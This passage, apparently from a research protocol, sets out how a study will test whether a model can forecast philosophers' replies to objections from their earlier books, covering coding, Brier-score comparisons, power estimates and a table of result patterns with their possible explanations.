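Wen and colleagues tested whether their model favoured famous names by adding the names of well-known laboratories to descriptions of losing ideas. This study can run its model with and without the critic's name. Thinkers may treat famous critics differently, so a change in the forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, but the team should know how much of the score depends on the name.

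*Coding* begins when the replies arrive, which must be by 30 September 2028. Two coders who haven't seen any forecast assign the stance codes independently and report their agreement, and then a third person settles their disagreements. Six months after finishing a reply, each thinker answers four of the 12 objections again, in one paragraph each, without looking at the printed text. That would give up to 96 repeated answers. If the thinkers were consistent 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The last of these answers arrives by 31 March 2029, coding ends on 31 May, and the team runs the scoring program once, on 1 June.

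*The main result* is the difference in Brier score, on the new half only, between the model with the thinker's own books and the same model with the other philosopher's books. To calculate an interval, the team repeatedly resamples the 24 thinkers with replacement, keeping each thinker's pairs together, and recalculates the difference. If ρ is 0.1 and the forecasts differ about as often as in the earlier example, a study of this size could reliably detect a gain of about ten points of accuracy. It would probably miss a gain of four points, so a small difference should count as inconclusive, not as proof that the books are useless.

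*Results by stance code* will be less precise. If thinkers concede something in 25% of the pairs, the new half will contain 72 concessions, about three from each thinker, and accuracy on them will have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Perhaps 14 would be full concessions, too few to report separately, so the team should combine them with the partial ones. It must also report how often the model predicted a concession when the thinker made none, because a model that always predicts concession would get every actual concession right.

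*Results by fame* compare how the model does on the 144 famous replies in the old half with how it does on the 144 obscure ones. The new half tests the same model on replies it can't have seen. Comparing the halves needs care, because journal symposia and replies volumes differ in length, in layout and in how well the critics know the thinker.

### Result patterns and their likely explanations

Each pattern below has a damaging explanation and at least one innocent one. The last column lists possible ways to tell them apart.

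| Result | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on famous replies only | The model remembers the replies or later accounts of them, though famous objections may also be clearer | Score on replies written after the forecast |
| Success on rejections, failure on concessions | The model has learned that thinkers usually reject objections | Whether its probability of concession is higher for replies that did concede |
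| Beats the base rate equally well without the thinker's books | It is using the wording of the objection, or already knew the thinker from training | Score with the thinker's name removed |
| Same score with another philosopher's books from the same school | It predicts the school's view | Pairs where the thinker departed from the school |
| Does well only where the critic also did | The critic's essay contains the expected answer | Recall on reply points that the essay doesn't mention |
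| Right stance, wrong reply points | It can tell that the thinker will resist but not why, or the judges match points too strictly | Matches by people who know the thinker's work |
| Right reply points, wrong stance | It knows the thinker's arguments but misjudges how far the objection will move them | Reply points again, after revealing the real stance |
| Very good on three thinkers, no better than the base rate on the others | A few thinkers produce the whole average | The result with each thinker left out in turn |
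| Accuracy above the thinker's self-agreement | The thinker usually gives one kind of answer, or changed their mind between the two | Number of repeated objections and the time between answers |
| Model and specialists fail on the same pairs | The thinker worked out the answer while writing, or the coders made a mistake | A fresh coding of those pairs, and the thinker's drafts |
| Specialists succeed where the model fails | The earlier books contain the evidence, but the model didn't use it | The passages that specialists say they relied on |
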